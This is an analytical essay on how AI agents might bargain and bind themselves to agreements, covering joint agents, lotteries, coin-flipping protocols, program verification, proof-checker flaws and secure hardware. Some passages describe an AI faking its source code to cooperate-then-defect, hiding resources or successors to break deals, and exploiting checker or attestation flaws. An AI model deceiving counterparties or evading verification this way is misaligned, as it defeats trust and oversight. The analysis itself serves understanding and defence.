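Another suggestion was to hand the resources over gradually and in full view, so that neither party ever has much more at risk than the other. The objection is that if the parties can make each step safe, they can make a single transfer safe in the same way, and if they can't, they still risk losing something at each step.

Some resources cannot be transferred in steps. Suppose A's workshop is worthless without a licence, and the licence can only be transferred whole. A gradual transfer then gives A no protection. Dai's provision still protects A, because if B withholds its workshop, the joint agent uses the licence on A's behalf and earns A 40.

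This works only if the licence is worth as much to the joint agent as it was to A. If the issuing authority cancels licences when they change hands, A loses 40 by going first, even if the agent serves A faithfully. The reader who raised the case of privileges and obligations towards outsiders assumed that they would be drafted to pass to a successor. Where they are not, A and B need the authority's consent before they start, so they still depend on an outside party, which joint construction was supposed to make unnecessary.

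### Watching the construction

Dai acknowledged that the proposal assumed the necessary technology would be available. Each party must observe the joint agent's construction closely enough to catch tampering by the other, which is hard if they are far apart. Both must also agree to hand everything to this successor, which people may be less willing to do than machines.

The parties also have to understand the agent they are building. A contract to run two workshops and divide the earnings might fit in a short program, but an agent that pursues both parties' goals needs some representation of those goals, and an AI built from neural networks may not contain a readable one. Dai later suggested that such AIs could isolate the parts of their networks that encode what they want and build the successor to pursue a weighted average of their goals. Even then, Dai expected that they would have to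 look inside the networks to negotiate the weights. The comparison in *trade or merge?* therefore looks optimistic. A new agent has the advantage over an existing one that it has had no opportunity to hide anything, but it may still be hard to understand.

A party that watches the new agent also learns little about what the other has kept back. *Proof of Collusion* includes an objection by a commenter called Nisan, who imagines an AI that writes DUPOC, the program that cooperates when it finds a proof that its opponent will. The AI presents DUPOC as its own source code, the other side cooperates, and the AI defects. One proposed answer was to use protected hardware and audits of chip factories to prove that the AI and the program are the same. Joint construction relies instead on the handover of resources. An AI that has really handed them over can do little harm by ignoring the agreed program,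 because it no longer has the resources to defect.

The difficulty is verifying that it has given them up. In the online discussion *How could AIs see each other's source code*, one participant objected that a party could secretly build a second successor that defects, or fail to shut down. Another replied that the originals would not need to shut down, since the joint agent would outcompete them. That is reassuring only if the originals kept little. If B has hidden a machine that can take its workshop back, B can collect its 50 and then break the agreement. The same discussion notes that evidence that a computer runs one program does not show that it runs no other.

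A sceptic in that discussion concluded that trusting the joint agent is the original problem in a different form. This goes a little too far, since it is easier for two parties to watch one machine being assembled on neutral ground than to search each other's premises. But the handover brings back part of that harder task. The participants also compared the joint agent to the United Nations, which states founded and fund for common purposes, and the sceptic answered that the UN cannot stop its members from fighting. The member states kept their armies, so the comparison does show what happens without a full handover.

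### Enforcement without a choice of terms

Even with a perfectly reliable joint agent, the parties would still have to decide what it should do. In the 100-unit bargain, if A submits a 90–10 plan and B submits an even split, both can end up with nothing, just as they did with incompatible programs.

One reader therefore objected that Dai had explained how AIs would carry out agreements but not how they would reach them, which the reader considered the harder problem. Dai replied that the aim was only to do without courts, and that reaching an agreement was a separate problem. The reply is fair, because cooperative game theory, which studies what groups can achieve when agreements are binding, usually assumes enforcement, and joint construction would provide it without a trusted third party. *Strategic implications of AIs’ ability to coordinate at low cost*, a later essay by Dai, treats merging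 as a reason to expect AIs to coordinate more easily than people do, and on a larger scale.

The two problems are partly linked, however, because what each party would get without a deal affects the terms it can ask for. Suppose the workshop owners always divide the gain from merging equally. By spending 4 units, B could raise what its workshop earns alone from 40 to 52, without increasing the 100 that the two earn together. The gain from merging then falls from 20 to 8, so B gets 56, or 52 after its expenses, and A gets 44. B ends up 2 units better off and A 6 units worse off.

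A participant in another discussion of merging feared that this incentive would start an arms race before any merger. The reply was that the terms can reflect B's opportunity without B taking it. The parties could agree on 48 for A and 52 for B, and nobody would spend the 4 units. But if A doubts that B could do what it describes, B may have to spend the 4 units to prove it.

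## Using a lottery to settle terms during joint design

Two parties designing a joint agent can settle a disagreement between 48 units and 52 by choosing a number in between. Some prizes don't allow a compromise like this, and the parties may then need to use a lottery to decide what the agent will do.

### Why a joint agent may need chance

Dai imagined two AIs, one that wants paperclips and one that wants staples. Each gets a payoff of 1 if at least 60 per cent of the universe becomes its product, and 0 otherwise. They can't both succeed, but they can both fail, either by fighting a ruinous war or by converting half the universe each. An even split therefore gives both AIs a payoff of 0, though it is the obvious compromise when dividing 100 units.

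Suppose a paperclip AI and a staple AI build an agent that maximises the sum of their payoffs, and that this agent would have an 81 per cent chance of success with paperclips and an 80 per cent chance with staples. The agent will make paperclips, so the staple AI will get nothing and will refuse to merge if it knows these figures beforehand. If the agent instead puts slightly more weight on staples, it will make staples, and the paperclip AI will refuse.

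A fair coin would give the two AIs chances of 40.5 and 40 per cent, which both might accept. But the merged agent would rather make paperclips, which it values at 0.81, than toss the coin, which it values at 0.805, the average of its two options. An average can't exceed the larger of the two numbers, so an agent that maximises expected payoff never strictly prefers to randomise. Dai concluded that two AIs that are rational in the standard sense may agree to merge only into an AI that isn't rational in that sense.

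The parties can avoid this problem by making the coin toss part of their agreement and letting its result fix the weights that the agent will use from then on. The agent will be an ordinary maximiser whichever way the coin lands.

Fixed weights also fail for the 100 units, if both parties value every unit equally. Let the agent give A's units a weight of w and B's a weight of 1 − w. If A gets x units, the agent maximises

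wx + (1 − w)(100 − x).

Each unit moved from B to A changes this weighted sum by 2w − 1. If w is above one half, A gets everything, and if it is below one half, B does. At exactly one half, every split gives the same sum. Because the Pareto frontier is a straight line here, no choice of weights singles out a 60–40 split, but a lottery over weights can produce it on average. If the agent has a 60 per cent chance of caring only about A and a 40 per cent chance of caring only about B, A expects 60 units and B expects 40.

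For a single pile of units, the parties could write "60 for A" into the program. Weights are more useful for an agent that will face many decisions nobody can list in advance. Another remedy, which Critch (2017) suggests in *Toward negotiable reinforcement learning*, is to adjust the payoffs very slightly so that the frontier curves. If the agent counts x units as x − 0.001x², for example, a weight of about 0.511 on A selects the 60–40 split. This does not help the paperclip and staple AIs, because no outcome lies between their two goals.

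Critch also assumes that the machine can draw a random number at the start, store it, and follow the resulting policy permanently. The single draw is important in Dai's example because an agent that tossed a new coin for every galaxy would turn about half of them into each product, and both AIs would fail.

### Binding before the draw

States have fought over territory that neither would divide. The political scientist James Fearon argued that indivisible prizes could in principle explain war between rational states, because there may be no division that both prefer to fighting. Powell (2006), in *War as a Commitment Problem*, replied that there is always a lottery that both prefer to fighting. Suppose A would win a war with probability p, and the war would destroy a fraction d of the territory's value. A then expects p(1 − d) from fighting and B expects (1 − p)(1 − d). If they instead draw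 lots with the same odds, the territory keeps its full value, so A expects p and B expects 1 − p.

The difficulty with a lottery is getting the loser to accept the result. Suppose the total value at stake is 100, each side is equally likely to win a war, and war destroys 40 per cent of the value. Fighting is then worth 30 to each side, while a fair coin toss is worth 50. In the paperclip example, war would give each AI a 30 per cent chance of success, with a 40 per cent chance that neither is left able to succeed.

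| | Accepting the coin is worth | Fighting is worth |
|---|---|---|
| **Either side, before the toss** | 50 | 30 |
| **The winner, after the toss** | 100 | 30 |
| **The loser, after the toss** | 0 | 30 |

Both sides agree to the toss beforehand, but afterwards the loser would rather fight. If nothing prevents that, the toss only postpones the war, and each side expects 30 again. Powell compares the problem to arbitration, which saves two companies the cost of a lawsuit only if the loser can't go to court anyway. So the parties have to be bound before either learns the result.

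1. A and B build an agent that can pursue either goal, and both inspect it.
2. They hand over their resources.
3. They make the draw.
4. The agent adopts the winner's goal.

If the third step comes before the second, the loser still has the means to fight. A partial leak can cause the same problem, because a party that learns before handing over that its chance of winning has fallen below 30 per cent will back out, even though it might still win.

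When the parties can divide the prize, they can instead draw lots between a 70–30 and a 30–70 split. Each still expects 50 units on average. Because the loser gets 30, which is all that fighting would bring, neither party needs to be bound to accept the result. This method doesn't work where anything short of the whole prize is worthless.

### Drawing fairly at a distance

Cryptographers have studied how two people who distrust each other can toss a coin. *Coin Flipping by Telephone* (Blum, 1981) describes a newly divorced couple who live in different cities and need to decide who gets the car. Neither trusts the other to toss a coin and report the result.

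In the usual solution, each party picks 0 or 1 at random and sends the other a sealed version of its choice, called a commitment in cryptography. The seal must hide the number and stop its author from changing it. A hash can do this if the party appends a long random string to its number before hashing. Without that string, the other party could hash 0 and 1 and see which one matches. Once both have sent their sealed numbers, they open them and add the numbers, as the two programs did to choose a meeting slot. A wins if the sum is even and B wins if it is odd. For a 60–40 lottery, each can pick a number from 0 to 99, and A wins if the last two digits of the sum are below 60.

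One party has to open its number first, however. If A does, B knows the result before opening its own number and can quit if it has lost. Suppose the parties then start again with a new coin. B wins the first toss half the time, and if it loses and quits, it wins the second toss half the time, so its chance of getting the prize rises to 75 per cent.

More rounds of messages reduce this advantage but can't remove it. Cleve (1986), in *Limits on the Security of Coin Flips*, proved that if a procedure has r rounds and honest parties always agree on the result, one of them can shift the probability of the other's result by at least 1/(8r + 2) just by quitting at a well-chosen moment. The minimum shift is 10 percentage points for a single round and about 0.12 points for 100 rounds.

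The proof uses the fact that each party must have a fallback result at every stage in case the other goes silent. The two fallback results are independent before the parties exchange messages and always agree at the end, so the messages must create that agreement. A party can look at its own fallback result and choose whether to quit now or one message later. Cleve lists 4r + 1 simple strategies of this kind and shows that their average effect is at least the stated amount, so at least one of them must achieve it.

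Cleve also described a procedure that tosses r coins and takes the majority. A quitter can change the balance by only one coin, which limits the bias to the order of 1/√r. *Almost-Optimally Fair Multiparty Coin-Tossing with Nearly Three-Quarters Malicious*, by Alon and Omri, reports that in 2009 Moran, Naor and Segev found the first two-party procedure whose bias shrinks in proportion to 1/r, as Cleve's limit allows.

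Two opponents in a bargain can use a simpler rule, that whoever quits loses. Wu, Asharov and Shi, in *A Complete Characterization of Game-Theoretically Fair, Multi-Party Coin Toss*, point out that Blum's procedure with this rule gives neither party a reason to cheat. This is consistent with Cleve's result because a quitter still changes the odds, but only against itself. Chung, Guo and colleagues (2018), in *Game Theoretic Notions of Fairness in Multi-Party Coin Toss*, call this weak fairness. In their terms, Cleve ruled out strong fairness, under which a cheat can't noticeably shift the odds in either direction.

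The forfeit rule needs a reliable record of who stopped. If B can cut A's connection at the right moment, A appears to have quit and B collects the prize. Wu and colleagues create this record by having the parties post their messages on a public bulletin board, such as a blockchain. Somebody must also enforce the forfeit, which is easy if the joint agent already holds the resources.

A finished joint agent makes most of this machinery unnecessary. Each party can give the agent a secret number, and the agent adds the two numbers once it has both, so neither party sees the sum in time to quit. Cleve's limit applies when the parties can exchange messages only with each other, so it matters mainly if they want to toss a coin before the agent exists, perhaps to decide which of two agents to build. Wu and colleagues mention two other ways around the limit, a trusted setup and functions that are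 slow to compute. A slow function could keep the result unknown until it is too late to quit.

The problem is harder in larger groups because parties can collude. Chung and colleagues proved that if each of two results has at least two supporters, no procedure can stop a coalition of all but one of the parties from gaining. Wu and colleagues found that smaller coalitions can be stopped. With two supporters on each side, one supporter from each side can play Blum's game, and no two parties can profit by colluding. Even if the two players collude, exactly one of them wins, so their combined winnings don't change. Zhang and Wu (2025), in *Game-Theoretically Fair Coin Toss with Arbitrary Preferences*, extended such results to parties who rank several outcomes differently.

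### When one party brings its own lottery

So far, both parties have shared the draws. A party might also bring its own random device and disclose it while they are designing the agent. The numbers below are only illustrative.

A and B are designing an agent to divide 100 units. They get nothing if they fail to agree, and would ordinarily split the units evenly. A discloses that it has a device that, with probability p, makes it walk away if offered less than 70. Neither knows yet whether the device has bound A.

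B can hold out for an even split, or concede 70 units and keep 30. Holding out gives B 50 if A is free and nothing if A is bound, so its expected value is 50(1 − p), where p is the probability that A is bound. B therefore concedes when 50(1 − p) is below 30, that is, when p exceeds 0.4.

If the two open the device before settling, B concedes only to an A that is really bound and splits evenly with one that is free. A then expects 70p + 50(1 − p), or 50 + 20p, and B expects 50 − 20p. These are the payoffs for a weak and a strong device, with A's first:

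| | Device stays sealed | Both see the result first |
|---|---|---|
| **p = 0.2** | 40, 40 | 54, 46 |
| **p = 0.6** | 70, 30 | 62, 38 |

Let p be the probability that the device binds. If p is below 0.4, opening the device helps both parties because it prevents deadlock, and A gains 70p units while B gains 30p. If p is above 0.4, opening it moves 20(1 − p) units from A to B. A sealed device that binds 41 per cent of the time is worth as much to A as one that always binds. B therefore always wants the device opened, while A wants this only when p is below 0.4.

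The device is worth that much only if A can't open it either. If A could show B the result but didn't, B would suspect that the device had failed to bind A, because A would gladly have shown proof of being bound. B would then hold out for 50. Tatur's weak commitments depend on secrecy in a similar way.

If both parties bring such a device, each with the same p, and open both before settling, they get nothing when both are bound, and each expects 50(1 − p²) units. That is 48 units at p = 0.2 and 32 at p = 0.6, so both would have done better without devices. Settling while the devices are still sealed is worse still. At p = 0.6, an agreement to split evenly survives only if neither party turns out to be bound, so each expects 8 units from it. If B concedes 70 instead, the agreement still fails whenever B's own device has bound it. A then expects 28 units and B expects 12, both less than the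 32 each would expect if they opened the devices first.

Whether A should bring a device depends on how strong B's is. Assume again that the parties open any devices they bring. If A is bound, it gets 70 when B is free and nothing otherwise, so it expects 70(1 − p), where p is now the strength of B's device. If A is free, it expects 50 − 20p. Being bound is better only if p is below 0.4. Each party therefore wants a strong device if the other's is weak and no device if the other's is strong, so this is again a game of chicken.

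Either party can change the other's incentives by refusing to design an agent with anyone who is already bound. Suppose B refuses to work with any party that carries a device. If A knows this, it leaves its device behind, because bringing it would mean getting nothing instead of 50. A milder policy is for B to open the device and refuse only if it has bound A. A then expects 50(1 − p), which is still less than 50. If each party adopts one of these policies, both arrive unbound and can split the units or toss a fair coin for them.

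B loses 30 units each time it refuses a bound A, so the threat of refusal works only if A believes B would carry it out. B can reduce this loss by refusing only some of the time. If B refuses a bound A slightly more than two times in seven, A expects just under 50 units even when its device has worked, and again has no reason to bring it. But a party with a firm policy of refusal has also bound itself, and two parties that each reject anyone bound to anything could never start. They need to distinguish a commitment to a larger share from a commitment not to reward such commitments, and they may disagree about which is which if they have different ideas of a fair share.

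### Parties who expect different things

Both sides agree on the odds of a fair coin, but Dai also considered AIs that disagree about facts. Two AIs find a safe with a combination lock, and trying a combination costs a dollar. Each AI values the contents at 3 and the best other use of a dollar at 2. Each is 90 per cent sure it knows the combination, but they have different ones in mind. Separately, each would try its own guess, which it considers worth 0.9 × 3 = 2.7. A merged agent that averaged their beliefs would give each guess a 45 per cent chance. A try would then be worth only 1.35, so the agent would leave the safe alone. Both AIs foresee this and refuse to merge.

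Averaging was the mistake. The joint agent could instead try both guesses and give the contents to whichever AI guessed correctly. Each AI would then expect, by its own estimate, to get as much as it would have alone.

Critch proved a general version. Suppose two parties with different beliefs build a machine to act for them, and want a policy on the Pareto frontier, where each judges its own prospects by its own beliefs. The machine must then do two things. It must use each party's beliefs to estimate how well an action serves that party, and it must shift weight over time towards the party whose beliefs better predicted what the machine observes. If the starting weights are w for A and 1 − w for B, the weights after some observations stand in the ratio

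w × P(observations according to A) : (1 − w) × P(observations according to B).

In Critch's example, Alice and Bob own a robot that will divide a cake. Each values a whole cake at 30, half at 20 and none at 0. Alice is 90 per cent sure that the cake will look red to the robot's sensors, and Bob is 90 per cent sure that it will look green. If the robot always halves the cake, each gets 20. If it gives the whole cake to Alice when it sees red and to Bob when it sees green, each expects 0.9 × 30 = 27. The robot starts by giving their interests equal weight. A red reading shifts the weights to 9 to 1 in Alice's favour, and the robot gives her the cake. Critch showed that no robot with fixed weights can match this for both of them.

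The proof treats the two outlooks as one decision problem in which a hidden coin determines whether the world works as Alice believes and her payoffs count, or as Bob believes and his count. The best policy for this combined problem is on the Pareto frontier of the real one. As the machine makes observations, it updates its estimate of how the coin fell, and those estimates are the shifting weights. If the parties have the same beliefs, the weights stay constant.

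The robot is in effect settling a bet, and calling this "efficient" is a little generous. Halving the cake produces a total payoff of 40 units, while the bet always produces 30. If the sensors are equally likely to show either colour, Alice and Bob can each expect only 15, less than they would get by sharing. Both accept because each is confident of winning, but at least one of them must be overconfident.

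The shift can also be very large. Suppose A assigns a 60 per cent chance to each observation the agent later makes, and B assigns it 50 per cent. A's weight relative to B's grows by a fifth with each observation, and after 20 of them it is about 38 times its starting value. B might by then prefer to fight, as the loser of a coin toss would, so here too the parties need to be bound before the evidence comes in. Critch acknowledges that the theorem leaves out what each party could get without an agreement.

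Critch also makes the strong assumption that each party knows the other's beliefs and still disagrees after taking them into account. If Bob has tested the sensors and Alice hasn't, she should learn from him before she bets, and might give up some weight in exchange for what he knows. Either of them may also misreport their beliefs or alternatives to get better terms, and Critch leaves that problem open.

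### Deals that disappear when the uncertainty does

Parties that agree about the odds can still have reason to settle early. Forethought's *Should We Lock in Post-AGI Agreements Under Uncertainty?* (2026) applies this idea to an intelligence explosion, a period in which AI progress speeds up dramatically. In its example, the United States and China each have a 50 per cent chance of gaining a decisive advantage. The winner would control 10,000 units of resources and the loser 1.

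Each side cares about the order of magnitude of what it controls, so going from 100 units to 1,000 is worth as much to it as going from 1,000 to 10,000. The race gives each side an even chance of 10,000 units or 1, which is only as good to it as 100 units for certain. Agreeing to take 5,000 each is therefore far better for both. Giving each side 100 units would make both as well off as in the race, which leaves a surplus of 9,800 from the 10,000.

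In the paperclip case, the parties needed a lottery because half the prize was worthless to them. Here they already face a lottery and would give up a great deal to escape it. In both cases, they have to agree before anyone knows who has won.

Forethought calculates how the surplus shrinks as one side pulls ahead:

| Chance that the leading side wins | Surplus from a deal |
|---|---|
| 50% | 9,800 |
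| 90% | 6,016 |
| 95% | 3,688 |
| 99% | 879 |

Both sides will accept an even split only while each has at least about an 8 per cent chance of winning. If one side's chance is lower, the leader demands more than half. Waiting may bring the odds closer together or push them further apart, and if both sides estimate the odds properly, they can't expect a move in either particular direction. A move away from even odds destroys more surplus than an equal move towards them creates, so the expected surplus falls with time. The leader may still want to hold out for better terms, but the other side can offer it a larger share to settle now.

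These figures depend heavily on how little each side values a second 5,000 units. If each side valued every unit equally, a 50% chance of 10,000 units would be worth about as much as 5,000 guaranteed, and a deal would save them almost nothing apart from the cost of the race.

The agreement also has the same weakness as the coin toss. Once one side is confident of winning, it has every reason to break its word, and sanctions would do little to deter a state that is about to dominate the rest. Forethought considers several remedies, including an impartial military force that the two powers build together and AI systems control. The essay is more hopeful than not, but concedes that leaders may find such untested enforcement systems too strange to rely on. A deal that expires after 20 years would depend less on them, but the stronger side would dictate the terms of renewal, and both sides might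 race to become the stronger one.

An early deal can also be a bad one. In the 1990s, the Russian government gave every citizen vouchers for a share of the national wealth, and most people, struggling with hyperinflation, sold theirs almost immediately for very little. Forethought suggests limiting how much anyone can stake, perhaps to a tenth of their eventual claim, and cancelling deals that were unwise given what the parties could have known when they made them. The second safeguard has to be narrow, because the loser of any lottery would like to call the original terms a mistake, and if that were enough to cancel the deal, the lottery wouldn't bind either side.

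## What a counterparty has to verify

Joint agents, sealed devices and conditional programs all depend on the other side being able to inspect them and find what it was told to expect. B has to establish several things before it can rely on A's commitment, and evidence for one may not support the next.

### Five claims

Suppose A shows B a program that will bargain on A's behalf over 100 units. B needs five claims to be true.

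| Claim | How it could fail |
|---|---|
| The commitment says what it seems to say about the case at hand | A slip in the code makes it demand 90 where it appears to demand 50 |
| The text B inspected is what will run | A shows B one program and starts another |
| A cannot revoke it | A has kept a password that stops the program |
| A holds no other agent or resource that could undo it | The program gives B 50 units and a second machine takes them back |
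| It would have answered other commitments as A says | A describes it as firm, but it would have given way |

The last claim matters only for conditional commitments, and it concerns how they would respond in cases that never arise. Suppose A says that its program will demand 80 whatever B does, even if B has already bound itself to ask for more than 20. B considers binding itself to 20, runs A's program against that commitment, and sees a demand for 80. B also confirms that this program is the one that will run, that A can't stop it, and that A has no other way to interfere. So B binds itself to 20, although the program would have settled for 50 if B had bound itself to 50.

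B lost 30 units because the fifth claim was false, even though the first four were true. B won't find out later that it was false, because a firm program would have produced the same 80–20 split.

B could also have tried a demand for 50. That would have exposed this program, but not one that gives way only at 47. If A's program responds only to a whole number from 0 to 100, B can try all 101. If it instead reads the full text of B's program, B would have to try infinitely many texts.

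The fourth claim is difficult for a different reason. Leskelä, in *Commitment ability in multipolar AI scenarios*, points out that an AI system could secretly change something in its surroundings and then make itself fully readable, and that searching for such changes would take a lot of work. The system might also fail to disclose processes it started earlier that are no longer part of it. Leskelä considers a requirement to hide nothing relevant impossibly strict, because even small differences in what two parties know can matter.

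### The checking mechanism and its context

A distinction drawn in 2026 separates trust in a checking mechanism from trust in the context that gives its result meaning. Suppose A locks the title deed to its workshop in a vault with a timer, to show that it can't sell the workshop during the talks. B can examine the mechanism, which consists of the vault, the lock and the timer. B must also believe that A can't sell without the deed, which B can't learn by examining the vault. If the land registry issues duplicates, A could sell the workshop even though the vault works perfectly.

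B can test a mechanism against a specification. It judges the context from what it knows of registries, laws and people, and can seldom be as sure of the context as of the mechanism. The claim that A holds no other agent or resource is almost entirely about context, so better vaults do little to help B verify it.

Two failures in cryptocurrency illustrate the difference. The DAO was an investment fund that raised money from the public in 2016 and ran as a program on the Ethereum blockchain. In outline, when a member withdrew money, the program checked the balance, sent the money, and only then reduced the balance. The recipient could be another program, and an attacker used one that responded to each payment by requesting another withdrawal before the first had finished. Because the balance had not yet changed, the fund paid again. The attacker took about $50 million. The code ran as written,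 but it did not do what its investors thought it did. Anyone who had tried to prove that no member could withdraw more than their balance would have found the fault.

Terra, which collapsed in 2022, had no such fault. It issued a coin called UST that was meant to be worth a dollar. Nobody held dollars in reserve, but the program let anyone exchange one UST for a dollar's worth of a second coin, LUNA, which it created as needed. Redeeming a million UST would create 20,000 LUNA if LUNA traded at $50, but 2 million if it traded at 50 cents. Once holders lost confidence and rushed to redeem, the new coins pushed LUNA's price down, so each further redemption created more of them. The collapse wiped out $45 billion of market value in under a week. The program ran as committed throughout, but UST's value depended on people continuing to want LUNA, which the code could not guarantee.

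The DAO also shows that a commitment written in code can be revoked if enough users act together. After the theft, most of Ethereum's users adopted an altered version of the blockchain that returned the money. The investors were glad, but a party that had relied on the code being irreversible would have found that it was not.

### Checking beforehand and afterwards

The vault stops A from selling. A could instead ask the registry to alert B to any sale, but B would then learn of a breach only after it happened. The alert is useful if B can still respond, for example by keeping a deposit.

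*Cooperative AI via Decentralized Commitment Devices* (Sun, Stephenson and colleagues, 2023) describes the same choice for digital commitments. Designers can build in cryptographic proof that a program has run correctly, or monitor it and penalise breaches. At the time, most systems relied on monitoring because proof was expensive. Under monitoring, a penalty large enough to deter ordinary breaches may be too small to deter a rare, valuable one. Suppose B catches nine breaches in ten, and A, when caught, returns what it took and pays a penalty of 10 units. A breach worth 40 units then has an expected value to A of 0.1 × 40 − 0.9 × 10 = −5 units, while a breach worth 400 has an expected value of 31. Sun and colleagues mention a case in which somebody exploited such an imbalance and caused a loss of $20 million.

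### What can be proved about a program

B cannot have a checker that correctly reports, for every program A might submit, whether it will agree to an even split. This follows from Rice's theorem, which Henry Rice published in 1953. The theorem concerns properties of what programs do, as opposed to how they are written. No procedure can correctly determine, for every program, whether it has such a property, unless all programs have it or none do.

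1. Suppose the checker exists.
2. Take any program Q, and write a new program that first runs Q and agrees to an even split once Q has finished.
3. If Q finishes, the new program agrees to the split. If Q runs for ever, it never answers.
4. The checker's verdict on the new program therefore reveals whether Q ever finishes.
5. Alan Turing proved in 1936 that no procedure can determine this for every program. So the checker can't exist.

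The theorem is less of an obstacle to bargaining than it appears, because B needs to check only one program, and A wants the check to succeed. A can write its commitment as a 101-line table that gives its answer to each whole number B might demand, and B can read the whole table. A can also use a language without unbounded loops, in which every program is certain to finish, or supply a proof along with the program. B can check the proof mechanically, even if it was hard to find. B can refuse to deal with any program it can't check, so A has to supply one that B can.

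However, simple programs make crude commitments. A table that reacts only to B's demand responds the same way whether B is making an honest mistake about fairness or trying to exploit A. Leskelä doubts that simple automatic devices could represent most of the contracts that parties would find interesting. Such devices can also misfire when their designers misjudge the operating conditions, as nuclear warning systems have done because of unusual weather.

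### Formal verification

Formal verification means proving that a program meets a specification for every possible input. It is the best tool for establishing the content of a commitment, including how it would respond to commitments that nobody makes. For example, a proof that A's program refuses every demand above 50 covers a demand for 99 even if B never makes it.

Formal verification has worked well where engineers can state exactly what they want. Researchers who tested programs that translate C into machine code found hundreds of bugs in the mainstream ones and none in the verified core of one called CompCert. "A fair share" is much harder to specify, and a proof can't show that the specification captures what the parties meant.

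The software that runs can also differ from the code that was proved correct, a problem that *Interactive theorem proving is not adversarially robust* calls a semantic gap. One commenter replied that parties can write the program in the proof assistant's own language, which leaves only the compiler to check. That narrows the gap but doesn't close it. Someone who tested proved code in the proof assistant Lean found no errors in the code itself but found two outside it: a specification that omitted a way to crash the program, and a memory error in the underlying runtime.

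Ondras, in *Lean-Verified Handshake*, applies formal verification to commitments between AI agents that can't read each other. Each agent makes a binding declaration, through a shared program, that it will cooperate or defect. In games where both agents do best by cooperating, but cooperating alone is risky, Ondras proves in Lean that declaring cooperation is never worse than declaring defection. The proof assumes a truthful oracle, a source that reports correctly on the agents, and Ondras gives an example of an oracle that fails this condition. The result depends heavily on this assumption, which takes for granted the facts B was trying to verify. The result also has little bearing on dividing 100 units, where the parties disagree about which outcome is best.

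### Flaws in proof checkers

If A supplies a proof, B has to trust only the software that checks it. But in 2026, AI systems turned out to be good at finding flaws in such software. Tristan Stérin used Claude Opus 4.6 to search several proof assistants for flaws and found seven ways to make one of them, Rocq, accept a proof of something false. The search found no such flaw in Lean's kernel, the part that makes the final check of a proof.

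Others found the flaws in July. Release notes from Lean (2026) credit the first to Patrick Hulin, who had help from GPT-5.6 Sol. It let a malicious program make the kernel accept a contradiction, from which any statement follows. This gave attackers little new, because a program running alongside the kernel already had blunter ways to cheat, and the recommended procedure for checking untrusted proofs was unaffected.

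The next flaw was more serious. On 25 July Ramana Kumar published an AI-assisted "disproof" of the Collatz conjecture, an open problem about a simple rule for generating sequences of numbers. Lean's kernel accepted it, and so did a slightly outdated version of nanoda, an independent checker. According to the developers' postmortem, excerpted by skybrian in *Postmortem for Lean kernel soundness bug #14576*, the two checkers had unrelated bugs. The kernel didn't check certain parts of a definition. Nanoda checked them but missed a particular error, which the false proof placed in the parts the kernel skipped. The developers had a fix an hour after receiving the bug report, but Lean (2026) acknowledged that the flaw worked even against the recommended procedure. A security notice from Openwall (2026) compared the danger to a compromised software supplier, because any system that accepts outside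 proofs could inherit false results.

In September, Lean (2026) announced fixes for three more flaws, which Daniel Selsam of OpenAI had found using the company's internal models. Nanoda also accepted the false proof based on one of them. Trail of Bits' *A “proof” of Fermat’s Last Theorem that fits the margin* (2026) showed Lean marking a nonsensical proof as correct because of a fault outside the kernel, in how Lean splits up text. One remedy is to verify the checker itself. Carneiro reports in *Lean4Lean* that a project to do this has already caught another bug.

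These flaws are little reason to doubt proofs by honest mathematicians, because exploiting them took deliberately constructed input. But in a bargain, the person supplying the proof may gain by deceiving the checker. A second checker helps less against deception than against accidents. If two independent checkers each miss one error in a hundred, both will miss about one accidental error in 10,000, but someone who knows a flaw in each can get past both every time. A program like DUPOC, which cooperates once it finds a proof that its opponent will, could cooperate with a defector if its proof system had a similar flaw.

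### Secure hardware

A proof about a program's text does not show that A is running that program. Trusted execution environments address this problem. They are protected areas of a processor whose contents even the computer's owner is not supposed to be able to read or change. *Conditional Recall* (Schlegel and Sun, 2025) cites tests in which this protection slowed AI computations on Nvidia chips by no more than 7 per cent, so it is practical for large models. The most useful feature of these environments for B is remote attestation.

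1. A loads its program into the protected area.
2. The chip computes a hash of what A has loaded.
3. The chip signs the hash with a key that A can't read.
4. B checks the signature against the manufacturer's records, and compares the hash with that of the program it inspected.

If the attestation matches the text B inspected, B has evidence, even from a distance, that this text is what A is running. Watching the manufacture is meant to provide the same evidence, but attestation requires B to trust the chip's maker rather than its own observation. Attestation does not show what the program means or what else A owns.

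Making a commitment irrevocable can also help. *TEE hardened autonomous agent wallet with Simplicity pre execution* (2026) describes a design in which the key to an AI agent's bitcoin wallet stays inside a protected area of the hardware. The hardware signs a payment only if a contract approves it, and the contract is written in Simplicity, a language without unbounded loops. The agent may change its mind but can't make any other payment from that wallet, though it could still have a second one.

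The main weakness is physical access. In October 2025 researchers published an attack called *TEE.fail* on the current generation of secure server hardware. *Physical integrity, attestation, and the state of permissionless TEEs* reports that they forged an attestation with nonsense contents that passed at Intel's highest trust level. According to SecurityWeek, the attack also affects AMD's hardware and the attestation of Nvidia's AI chips. SecurityWeek also reports that Intel and AMD both regard attacks requiring physical access as outside what their products are designed to resist. That position may be reasonable for a company renting computers from a large cloud provider, but B needs protection from physical attacks because A will often own the building where the machine stands.

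The parties can put the machine with somebody else, or divide the trust among several providers. Stephenson, Miller and colleagues (2025), in *NDAI*, calculated how much protection the second method gives. An inventor wants to sell an idea, but an investor who has seen it has no reason to pay. So each sends an AI agent to bargain inside secure hardware, which deletes the idea if they don't reach a deal. Stealing the idea requires k providers to collude. If p is the chance of detecting each one's breach and C is the penalty, the idea is safe as long as its value is no more than

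kC × (1 − (1 − p)^k) / (1 − p)^k.

With a 50% chance of detection, the hardware can protect an idea worth as much as the penalty if there is one provider, and 21 times as much if there are three. The final formula assumes that the penalty applies if anyone detects any breach. An earlier line of the derivation instead gives the chance of being caught as p^k, which would mean that adding providers reduces security. If the idea is worth more than the limit, the inventor can still reveal part of it.

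The protection providers can offer depends on p, the chance that a provider is caught breaking into its own machine. If p is 1 per cent, three providers can protect an idea worth only about 9 per cent of the penalty.

The same arrangement could make inspection easier to accept. A may be reluctant to show B its whole program because the text could reveal the worst terms A would take. If B sends an inspecting agent into the protected area, the agent can read everything, report only whether the program passes, and be deleted. Schlegel and Sun suggest that separate instances of a language model could also check each other's reasoning for leaks before they forget what they have read.

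### Zero-knowledge proofs

Cryptography offers another way to check a program without seeing all of it. A zero-knowledge proof shows the other side that a statement is true and reveals nothing else. A could publish a hash of its program, then prove that the program with this hash demands 50 when it meets B's. *Proof of Collusion* describes a related technique that rewrites a long proof so that B can check it with high confidence by reading a few randomly chosen bits. This would help if the statement concerned something as large as an AI system.

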